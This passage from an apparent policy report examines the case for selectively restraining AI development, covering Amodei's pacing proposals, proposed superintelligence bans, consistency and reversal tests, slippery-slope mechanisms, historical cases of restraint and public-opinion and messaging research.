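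Amodei's case comes close to providing the test that the biologists' cases lacked, because the work he wants to restrict already makes a great deal of money. He knows as much about his field as Berg did about DNA, but his commercial interest gave critics a reason to distrust him whether he wanted AI development to go faster or slower. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei asked for a slowdown, while Berg asked for a halt.

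Many people who wanted a halt thought Amodei had offered almost nothing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported AI safety experts' warnings that his plan would still allow dangerous progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

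Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI is rapidly improving itself. Anthropic's experiment, with a 14-day wait for each, would then delay development by a total of 84 days. The proposed law, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would delay it by 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk, so the law is a much more serious offer. Even so, these totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

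Amodei's praise for technology also annoyed some of his natural allies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found it most frustrating that Amodei "feels obligated to open with stories about AI's great potential", and complained that he asserts, without argument, that things can go well. The stories do not seem to have won over many of his opponents either.

### Whether the demands grew

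Critics who fear that restrictions spread can compare what different people have asked for since 2023.

| Date | Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI's letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | AI that outperforms everyone at nearly every mental task | On scientific consensus about safety and strong public support |
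| March 2026 | Data centre bill | Building new data centres | When Congress passes safeguards |
| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits, and advanced AI development | Never for the bans; when federal rules are ready for the pause |
| November 2026 | Casar's "skinny bill" | AI that repeatedly designs better AI | When people have better control of it |
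| November 2026 | Amodei's speed limit | Using a new model to improve AI | After 60 to 90 days for each model |

FLI's 2023 demand applied to systems more capable than GPT-4. Many ordinary chatbots now exceed that threshold, though hardly anyone considers them dangerous. The 2025 statement would not restrict these chatbots, but it replaced a six-month pause with a prohibition that might never end.

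The Sanders–Casar bill is the best evidence for the critics' fear, since its sponsors set out to ban superintelligence but wrote a text that could cover existing products. Casar has since moved toward a narrower ban. In November he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. A day earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement alone would be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. That bill would need to define the term, which Schlangen observes the September bill uses once and never explains.

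## Does the position hold together? Tests of consistency and scope

Casar will have to define recursive self-improvement before anyone can tell what else his bill would ban. Anyone who wants to restrict one technology likewise has to define it, and also has to give a reason for restricting it. We can test that reason for consistency by writing it as a rule: if feature F justifies restricting technology X, it must justify restricting every technology Y that has F to the same degree. Someone who wants to restrict X but not Y then has to drop the rule or point to a further difference between them.

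### Trying the rule on vaccines, cars and cloning

Campaigners often object to a technology because it could do irreversible harm, could harm people who never agreed to the risk, or is new. The table shows how each reason applies to vaccines and cars, which most people want to keep, and to human cloning, which many countries ban.

| | Vaccines | Cars | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Very rarely, a fatal reaction | More than a million deaths a year | Possible death or lifelong illness of the child |
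| Harm without consent | Very rarely, when a live vaccine spreads to others | Pedestrians, and people who breathe the fumes | The child |
| Novelty | In the 1790s, and again with each new type | In the 1890s | Still new |

If any irreversible harm counts as a reason to ban a technology, the case for banning cars is stronger than the case for banning cloning, because nobody can undo a death on the road. An opponent of cloning can avoid this conclusion by counting only harms that a whole society could never repair. That standard permits cars and vaccines, but it also permits cloning, because a country that regretted allowing it could stop.

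The consent rule also counts most heavily against cars. It applies oddly to cloning, because no child agrees to be born, so consent alone would rule out having children at all. A better argument against cloning is that many cloned animals have died before or soon after birth, and a cloned child would run a similar risk for very little benefit to anyone. This argument weighs harm against benefit, so anyone who uses it must also count the benefits of AI or nuclear power.

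Restricting technologies because they are new would rule out far too much. It would have stopped vaccination in the 1790s and would stop a safer car today, but it would leave an old technology alone however many people it killed. Novelty is a good reason to test a technology, because people know little about it, but it is no further reason for restraint once the tests are done.

Campaigners against superintelligence make a stronger case by combining three features, objecting to harm that is extreme, irreparable and imposed on people who never agreed to it. Mirror bacteria would also cause such harm if the biologists' predictions are right, but vaccines, cars and cloning do not. The rule may also cover research that its supporters favor. A biologist who uses it against mirror life, for example, would have to consider whether it also covers experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more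 easily.

Some real arguments for restraint fail the test of consistency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of human challenge trials warned that deliberately infecting volunteers might damage public trust in vaccines. *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines* (2022) argues that some of these warnings, applied consistently, would also have ruled out most ordinary COVID-19 vaccine trials.

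Governments are not very consistent either. The European Commission's guidance says precautions should be consistent with similar measures already taken. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease.

### Precaution forbids inaction too

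At a Senate hearing on cloning in 2002, the president of Friends of the Earth endorsed one of the strictest forms of the precautionary principle, which would block a risky activity until evidence shows that it will do no damage. Critics usually object that such a rule would be ruinously expensive, but Sunstein argues that it gives no guidance at all. Doing nothing also creates risks, so the rule forbids inaction as well as action. For example, requiring long drug trials protects people from harmful drugs, but other people die waiting for effective ones.

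His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how hard it can be to identify the cautious choice. Cutting the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, or at least $1.8 million to $40 million per life saved. But the head of the environmental agency warned that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug wells, where the water contained even more arsenic.

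Sunstein thinks people overlook these conflicts because they notice only some of the risks. Losses bother them more than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human meddling.

A defender of selective restraint can accept all this, because Sunstein rejects only strict versions of the precautionary principle and accepts weak ones such as the Rio Declaration. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, with more research when evidence is weak, public warnings when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. The defender then has to compare the risks of restricting a technology with the risks of allowing it. This is fairly easy for mirror bacteria, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them. For nuclear power, the comparison has to include the risks of the coal that replaced it.

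It can also be reasonable to accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid a disaster. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. The same preference leads people to buy insurance. It supports restraint when only building the technology could cause the disaster. But some people also expect AI to prevent disasters, so the preference doesn't settle whether to build it or hold back.

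### The reversal test

People may also prefer the present because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the customers with a reliable supply chose the combination they already had, and so did 58 per cent of those with an unreliable one. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose what the other group had.

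Bostrom and Ord designed their test for people who think it would be bad to change some quantity, such as average human intelligence, in one direction. They ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad is claiming the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels are likely to be peaks of this kind, so that person has to explain why the present one is.

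The 2023 pause letter looks vulnerable because it set its limit at GPT-4. A critic could ask why the best level of AI would be the one that existed that March.

Bostrom and Ord allow several answers. A change may take more effort than it is worth, as might be true if the United States switched to metric units. The possible losses may also be much larger than the possible gains. This second answer is the natural one for a defender of restraint, who need not claim that GPT-4 was ideal. Slightly better AI might be an improvement, but at some unknown point above the present level, further advances may suddenly lead to disaster.

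Bostrom and Ord point out that unknown consequences include unknown benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could never have foreseen music or literature. The defender therefore has to argue that the bad surprises outweigh the good ones. (People who fear superintelligence may not find the example comforting, because every other human species has died out.)

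Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is also less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Superintelligence would be such a change. The test hardly applies to mirror bacteria, because people either build them or don't, so there are no levels to compare.

A second version of the test separates dislike of change from dislike of the result. Suppose a poison in the water made everyone slightly less intelligent, and a gene therapy made up for the loss. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than ever. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that most people do not really think higher intelligence would be bad.

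We can tell a similar story about AI. A fault weakens every computer chip, engineers make up for it with better software, and then the fault clears up, leaving AI much more powerful than before. Someone who expects powerful AI to kill everyone would want the fault back, which is consistent with their reason for opposing AI. An opponent who was happy to leave the chips working was probably objecting to change itself.

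Philosophers disagree about how much the test proves. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it can be rational to favour a valuable thing because it already exists. This may justify keeping an old building that an architect could improve on, but it is too broad a reason to restrict a technology, because nearly every invention replaces something that somebody valued.

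### How one restriction can lead to another

Even a consistent rule can expand after it becomes law. The law professor Eugene Volokh describes several ways this can happen in a 2003 article. The first law may change what a second would cost, what voters think, or who has power. People who can tell the two policies apart now may therefore not do so later, contrary to a common reply that Volokh also considers.

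The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* gives the example of gun registration, which takes nobody's gun away but makes later confiscation cheaper because the police know where to look. Buterin's system for weekly authorisation of AI chips might have a similar effect, since a later government could adapt it for another purpose. To show that this has happened, a critic would need to find a restriction that officials had previously thought too expensive and that relied on an earlier restriction's equipment or records.

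A law can also change people's attitudes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to ban guns completely and thought a ban on assault weapons was useful mainly to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons". Surveys would be good evidence of this effect if they showed that support for the next restriction rose after the first law passed, but did not rise in similar places without the law.

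Voters sometimes let a small extension pass even though their views haven't changed, because they can't be bothered to fight it or are afraid of looking extreme. The Volokh Conspiracy calls this "a plausible phenomenon, but far from a certain one". A critic could look for a series of minor extensions that passed with little debate, and then ask voters whether they would have accepted them all at once.

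The first decision may also create an organisation that lobbies for the second. In an example from The Volokh Conspiracy, legalising marijuana creates companies that can afford to lobby for the right to advertise it, so the slippery slope leads towards fewer restrictions. The AI department that Sanders and Casar propose might lobby for wider powers, but AI companies already spend heavily to oppose limits. Budgets and lobbying records would show who was lobbying and how much they were spending.

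The least obvious mechanism starts with people breaking the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) describes voters who want marijuana to be legal but, once there is a ban, would rather enforce it harshly than let people ignore it. These invented figures for 100 voters show how much difference such people can make.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
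|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Strict ban | Light ban | No ban |
| 20 | Light ban | No ban | Strict ban |
| 25 | No ban | Strict ban | Light ban |
| 20 | No ban | Light ban | Strict ban |

In a direct vote, a strict ban loses to no ban by 65 to 35. But a light ban beats no ban by 55 to 45, and a strict ban then beats a light one by 60 to 40. The two votes produce a law that most voters would have rejected if it had been put directly against no ban. The same 65 people would also vote to repeal it, so the slippery slope leaves them stuck with the strict ban only if repeal is harder than tightening or if nobody proposes repeal.

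People do evade new restrictions. *Age verification and public adaptation* examined US state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Three months after a law passed, searches for a large compliant site had fallen by about 51 per cent, while searches for non-compliant sites and for software that hides a user's location had risen. To show the whole mechanism, a study would also have to find that the evasion won over opponents of the original law.

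*The Slippery Slope*, a University at Buffalo paper by a group of political scientists, argues that slippery slopes can also arise because voters learn from small changes in policy. If a mild restriction does little harm, people may reasonably accept a stronger one. Experience can also lead to weaker restrictions, as it did when the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA.

Lawmakers can guard against some of these slopes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* suggests that constitutions can act as barriers. Gun owners who were sure that the courts would block confiscation would have less reason to oppose a gun register. Campaigners against one kind of AI could ask for a law that protects other kinds, and would probably lose little.

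### Technologies held back while others advanced

Restrictions can spread through these mechanisms, and history gives some idea of whether they usually do. Countries considered or began roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological "death dust". American planners abandoned a scheme to secure radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. The same countries developed jet airliners, computers and satellites in those decades, so giving up a weapon did not halt technology in general. But most of the abandoned projects had few civilian uses, so they are weak evidence about restricting a general-purpose technology.

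Two of Maas's older cases are less reassuring. People in England left mechanised sawmills undeveloped for centuries because many wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A vague law could discourage legal work in much the same way. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, but for most of that time they also kept out most foreign trade, so this was not one narrow restriction in an otherwise open country.

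Maas expects restraint to be harder for AI than it was for technologies that took a long time to develop and made no money along the way, or that a single institution controlled.

AI Impacts has studied cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for others. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, a taboo kept scientists to one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, a journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year.

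Opposition to outdoor experiments outlasted the taboo on publishing. According to AI Impacts, scientists had tried to arrange two experiments since 2010, and neither had gone ahead by 2023. But Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that in April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico. So the taboo on experiments weakened too, while work on solar panels and wind turbines continued throughout.

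Opponents of geoengineering make slippery-slope arguments of their own. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the climate scientist Katharine Ricke describes well-founded anxiety about small experiments and "what they will lead to next and next and next". As AI Impacts points out, people oppose the experiments partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. Such a restriction can last indefinitely whether or not the danger is real. The biologists who warned about mirror life avoided this problem by allowing safe studies that might prove them wrong.

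AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that holding back challenge trials during the pandemic led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. That range depends on how much sooner vaccines would have arrived, which is hard to know. Volunteers were plentiful, with 38,659 people from 166 countries signed up by the time British regulators approved a trial, according to Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*. Researchers still produced vaccines in record time by other methods. The restraint therefore did not cause general stagnation, but even a restriction that stays narrow can cause many deaths.

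AI Impacts doubts that these cases show much about resisting strong incentives. Earlier vaccines would have benefited the public enormously, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. AI companies expect to keep a larger share of their products' value, so they have more reason to fight a restriction.

The evidence also has the selection problem that Maas warned about, because technologies that people abandoned early are hard to count. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for examples of restraint. This is a sensible way to begin, but it cannot show how often restrictions collapse or spread. It is also impossible to measure what an abandoned technology would have become. If people in 1880 had given up electricity, their descendants might think the decision had done no harm because their steam engines worked well.

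### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have practised selective restraint for longer than any modern campaign. Each church district, usually of a few dozen families, has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the *Ordnung*. When a new device appears, some members may start using it while the ministers watch what happens. If it seems to draw people away from their families or neighbours, the ministers may ask members to give it up. Twice a year, before communion, the members meet to review the rules and affirm that they agree with them. A serious disagreement can delay communion.

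The resulting rules follow a fairly clear idea, though they look strange to outsiders. They are meant to limit dependence on the outside world and to protect family life and mutual aid. Many districts refuse electricity from the public grid but allow batteries, solar panels or workshop tools that run on compressed air. Some let farmers use a tractor engine to power machinery in the barn but not to work the fields. Members who may not own a car can usually hire a driver, and most accept modern hospitals. Neighbouring districts often reach different answers, so they can see how each other's choices turn out.

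These rules have lasted without becoming a refusal of all technology. Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which tracks the Amish population, estimated it at about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024. The population grew about 3.4 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it roughly every 20 years. Very little of this growth comes from converts. Researchers commonly estimate that at least 85 per cent of children raised Amish join the church. If a couple has six children and 85 per cent of them join, about five people replace the original two. If only a third joined, the population would stop growing.

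The Amish are good evidence that a community can restrict some technologies for generations and keep most of its members. But they rely on solar panels, engines and medicines that other people invented, so their example is poor evidence about what would happen if everyone did the same.

Amish rules also bind only those who accept them. People join by adult baptism, and those who decide against it can usually keep in touch with their families. Leaving after baptism is much harder, because the church may shun former members, and Amish schooling normally ends at about fourteen, which limits the jobs they can get elsewhere. Since people can still leave, high retention is some evidence that the rules are tolerable, though not proof that everyone is content. A national ban can't be judged this way, because few people can move abroad to escape it, and no one could escape a worldwide ban by moving.

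This freedom to leave is also why the Amish method cannot do what campaigners against superintelligence want. It works for cars and telephones because a district can avoid most of the harm it fears by not using them. Giving up mirror bacteria would not protect a district if a laboratory in the next state released some. A restriction against that kind of danger has to bind people who disagree with it. Because they cannot leave, they need some other protection, such as a vote on the law and a fixed date for reviewing it.

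## What persuades the public: surveys and experiments

A democratic government can bind people who disagree with a law only if enough others support it. Campaigners for selective restraint therefore have to persuade a public that may not share their distinctions between technologies. Pollsters have asked many questions about AI, and several groups have tested which warnings persuade people. There is much less evidence on whether campaigners can avoid the anti-progress charge by changing how they speak.

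### Whether people judge technologies one by one

In a Eurobarometer survey in spring 2021, the European Commission asked nearly 27,000 people in the EU how various technologies would affect their way of life over the next twenty years. Solar energy did best, with 92 per cent expecting a positive effect. The figure was 86 per cent for vaccines and the fight against infectious disease, and 61 per cent for AI.

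The Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question that November, about whether the widespread use of certain technologies would be good or bad for society. It found that 46 per cent thought facial recognition by the police would be good and 27 per cent thought it would be bad, while 26 per cent thought driverless cars would be good and 44 per cent thought they would be bad. At least 20 per cent must therefore have approved of facial recognition without approving of driverless cars, so these people were not simply for or against technology.

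Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021, when 37 per cent told Pew they were more concerned than excited about its use in daily life. By June 2025 the figure was 50 per cent of 5,023 adults, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Yet 74 per cent wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 73 per cent wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views.

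British opinion is similar. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that people are more positive about well-defined uses such as assessing cancer risk. The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, but GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, also finds that support varies widely by application.

Some people object to AI as a whole. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports an April 2026 survey of the British public in which 48 per cent said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether, and only 24 per cent thought AI was positive for humanity. Many evidently use it anyway. A survey by DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, which ended in March 2026, found that even in north-east England, where use was lowest, 51 per cent used AI.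 King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June poll of 2,055 adults in which 42 per cent, including some who were positive about AI, said they deliberately limited their use, mostly because of privacy and security.

None of this shows whether people would outlaw one kind of AI and keep the rest. The Future of Life Institute came closest to asking in autumn 2025, when it polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. But the institute was campaigning for that position, and people can easily agree to wait "until it is safe" when the question doesn't mention what they would give up in the meantime.

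General questions about regulation have a similar weakness. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering several countries, people rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to close every laboratory could both answer 7.

### Byrnes's forecast

In her 2022 essay, Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thought trying to slow AI through regulation would fail. His reason was that "everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.) likes scientific research and technological development", because it creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected the attempt to backfire by making AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

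Byrnes was wrong about voters, at least on AI. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The post also reports that 89 per cent of people in Britain want an independent AI regulator with real powers. Grace had seldom had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including taxi drivers and a make-up artist, and she guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who moved in the same circles as the safety researchers. Her evidence was anecdotal, but the polls support her view better than they support Byrnes's.

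Legislatures have behaved much more as Byrnes predicted. Congress has passed none of the bills to halt or ban advanced AI, Britain's AI bill has stalled, and the EU has delayed parts of its AI Act. Byrnes has been mostly right about the outcome so far, but the public's love of technology can't be the explanation. The LessWrong post suggests a different one, citing a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared public opinion with government decisions on nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect, while those of organised interests and the rich had a substantial effect. The post argues that this changes when an issue starts to decide elections, which AI safety has not yet clearly done.

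Local governments are an exception. According to the post, community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned data centres in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Most of these residents were worried about water, noise and electricity bills. Developers who lose in one county can try the next, so the sums do not measure how much the protests have slowed AI.

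Byrnes's forecast about researchers has held up poorly. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. People who thought safety advocates were morons are unlikely to have signed it. The signers were self-selected, however, and other researchers have different priorities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose title continues "our survey suggests not", lists misuse, misinformation and lost jobs among researchers' worries. But researchers who think extinction unlikely can still respect those who fear it, as Ng does.

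### Which warnings make people act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to know why so few of the people who worry about AI do anything about it. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called this a "mobilization gap". The group planned to show people different harms, such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction, and to measure both what they said they intended to do and whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign.

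*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the main results of a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned people to read about different harms, and combined the measures of willingness to act into an index.

| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
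| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores rank the harms against one another. They aren't percentages, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of the people who read about it took action. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This evidence is weaker than the ranking, because the researchers controlled what people read but not how angry they became, and angry people may already have been more willing to sign. If anger does matter, campaigners may find more of it among young people. Newswav's *Anxiety around AI is growing rapidly in the US, research shows* cites a Gallup poll in which anger about AI among Generation Z rose from 22 to 31 per cent in a year, while excitement fell from 36 to 22 per cent.

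Extinction also came last in an earlier test by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tried messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and harm to children got the strongest response. They suggest extinction did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and have nobody in particular to identify with in a story where everyone dies. The last explanation is consistent with *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about AI harm made readers more concerned, but stories about an identifiable victim had a larger effect than stories about statistics.

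Warnings about extinction still have some use. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that reading about existential risk made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more. So talking about extinction does not seem to draw attention away from lost jobs, which some critics had feared it would.

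A message can also change what people do without changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to persuade people on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Depending on the AI's strategy, the share of people who signed a real petition rose by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The effects on support for the petition's aims varied far more, from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation, and there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. A message that raises concern therefore won't necessarily get people to sign a petition, and a large number of signatures doesn't prove that anyone has changed their mind.

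Attendance at protests is an even rougher guide, partly because marching takes much longer than signing a petition. The LessWrong post contrasts about 300 people at a PauseAI march in London in February 2026 with more than 1,800 signatures against one data centre in Pennsylvania, and treats the gap as the trial's finding "written in behaviour". By 21 November, PauseAI could draw around 1,000 people to a rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

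The trial also took place before the events of that summer and autumn. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how extinction had gone from an esoteric debate to "a gut-level question". Extinction might rank higher if the trial were repeated.

### Ng's objection to message-testing

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng criticises a large study by "a UK group" that tested alarming messages. He does not name the study but thanks the AI Panic blog for pointing it out. He almost certainly means the Social Change Lab trial. AI Panic had covered a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, according to Reletter's list of its issues (*AI PANIC*), and Ng reports that messages about extinction failed while those about the environment did well. His remark that lost jobs and harm to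 children also motivate people fits the study by Trippenbach and colleagues better, so he may have had both in mind.

Ng accepts that warfare, jobs and children's welfare are serious subjects, but he objects that campaigners will choose among them by what persuades people. He expects a flood of messages about the environment, and he thinks the public already believes data centres are much worse for it than they are. He says that when he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the speaker's position is consistent or they are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

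He is right about the purpose of the research. The proposal promised campaigners "strategic intelligence", and a message test can only show which messages move people, not whether those messages are true. A group that fears extinction but campaigns about water bills is also likely to get the wrong law, because a town can solve its water problem by moving the data centre. The group would also give critics good evidence for their suspicion that its stated reasons are not its real ones.

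Testing messages is not dishonest in itself. A campaigner who believes that AI threatens both jobs and human survival can reasonably start with jobs. Companies that want more AI pay for the same kind of research. In *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the consultancy Teneo looked for the pro-AI arguments most likely to win over Britain's "swing voters" and warned that others "clearly fail to resonate".

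### Three pieces of advice

Campaigners are often told to declare their support for technology in general, offer an alternative, and find speakers who argue against their own interest. The experiments on AI messages described above varied the harm or the story, so they do not test any of this advice. Researchers could test the first piece directly and cheaply by giving all participants the same argument for banning superintelligence, adding an opening paragraph in praise of vaccines and nuclear power for half of them, and comparing the results.

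The closest evidence comes from research on climate change. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) asked 3,000 people in the United States and England to judge a study of global warming. Some had first read an article calling for tighter limits on carbon emissions, and others an article calling for research into geoengineering. Those who had read about geoengineering were less divided along cultural lines over whether the study was sound. People who admire industry and invention were apparently more willing to hear about a danger when the proposed solution did not sound like an attack on them. This is encouraging for campaigners who like technology, but the article offered technology as the solution, whereas a campaigner who praises vaccines and then asks for a ban on superintelligence is still proposing a restriction.

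A similar experiment gives some support for offering people an alternative. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) told some participants that the answer to climate change was government regulation and told others that it was free-market technology. Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those told about regulation accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures, compared with 55 per cent of those told about free-market technology. The alternative has to be one that the audience likes, and the appropriate technology movement struggled to offer one. For AI, the alternative might be narrow medical systems, since people already approve of using AI against cancer, but this is a guess.

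Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had students read an argument about the power of the courts that supposedly came from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should be weaker, but was very persuasive when he said they should be stronger. Adam Berinsky (2017) found that the best person to correct a rumour about "death panels" in Barack Obama's health care reforms was a Republican, who had no political reason to defend them.

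This is hard to apply to AI because audiences disagree about where a speaker's interest lies. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, some people may think he is risking his own profits, and others, such as Ng, may think he is seeking an advantage over competitors. An employee who gives up a well-paid job to speak out is harder to suspect of self-interest, which may partly explain why Coxon's posts spread so far. View counts don't measure how many readers he persuaded.

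*Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety needs an equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that publishes free advice on wording and trains trusted people to use it.

### Whether radical allies help

Moderates often worry that extremists will discredit them. Experiments suggest that whether they do depends on whether the public can tell the two apart. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, lowered support for the movement behind them. In experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate change, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) instead described two factions of one movement. When one faction used radical tactics, people became more supportive of the moderate one because it looked reasonable by comparison.

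The benefit came from the other faction's tactics. More radical aims did not have this effect, so calls to end all AI may not make a ban on superintelligence look mild by comparison.

Some evidence comes from real protests. Researchers at Social Change Lab and elsewhere surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have grown more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The change was small, and the survey measured support for an organisation rather than a law. A commenter on *Protest movements*, an earlier Social Change Lab report, had objected that people questioned about a protest may give the answers they think researchers want. Social Change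 Lab agreed that its surveys had limits and said it had given them its lowest rating as evidence.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab nonetheless told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a key lesson from the climate movement was "strategic and tactical diversity". That lesson is hard to apply to AI because few people can tell the campaign groups apart, and the contrast that helped moderates in the experiments requires an audience that sees two factions. Critics have good reason to describe the groups as a single faction, and they have had incidents to cite. For example, one issue of AI Panic linked a firebombing in April 2026 to a man who had posted in PauseAI's online forum.

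### How a cause becomes partisan

A campaign can win over most of the public and still fail if it becomes identified with one party. Jeffrey Heninger, who has worked with AI Impacts, studied the best-known American example in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024). He found that American environmentalism is unusually partisan compared with other issues, environmentalism in other countries, and its own past. The House passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 374 votes to 1, and a Republican president signed it. Large majorities of both parties also voted to strengthen the law in 1990.

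Heninger concludes that the later split was not inevitable and came largely from choices by politicians, campaigners and lobbyists. Environmental groups grew closer to the Democrats and their opponents in industry grew closer to the Republicans, which gave each party's voters a reason to distrust the other side. This is one country's history, so it can't show what would have happened if environmental groups had kept their distance from the Democrats. But it suggests that a cause can lose support among people who once agreed with it, even when the evidence hasn't changed.

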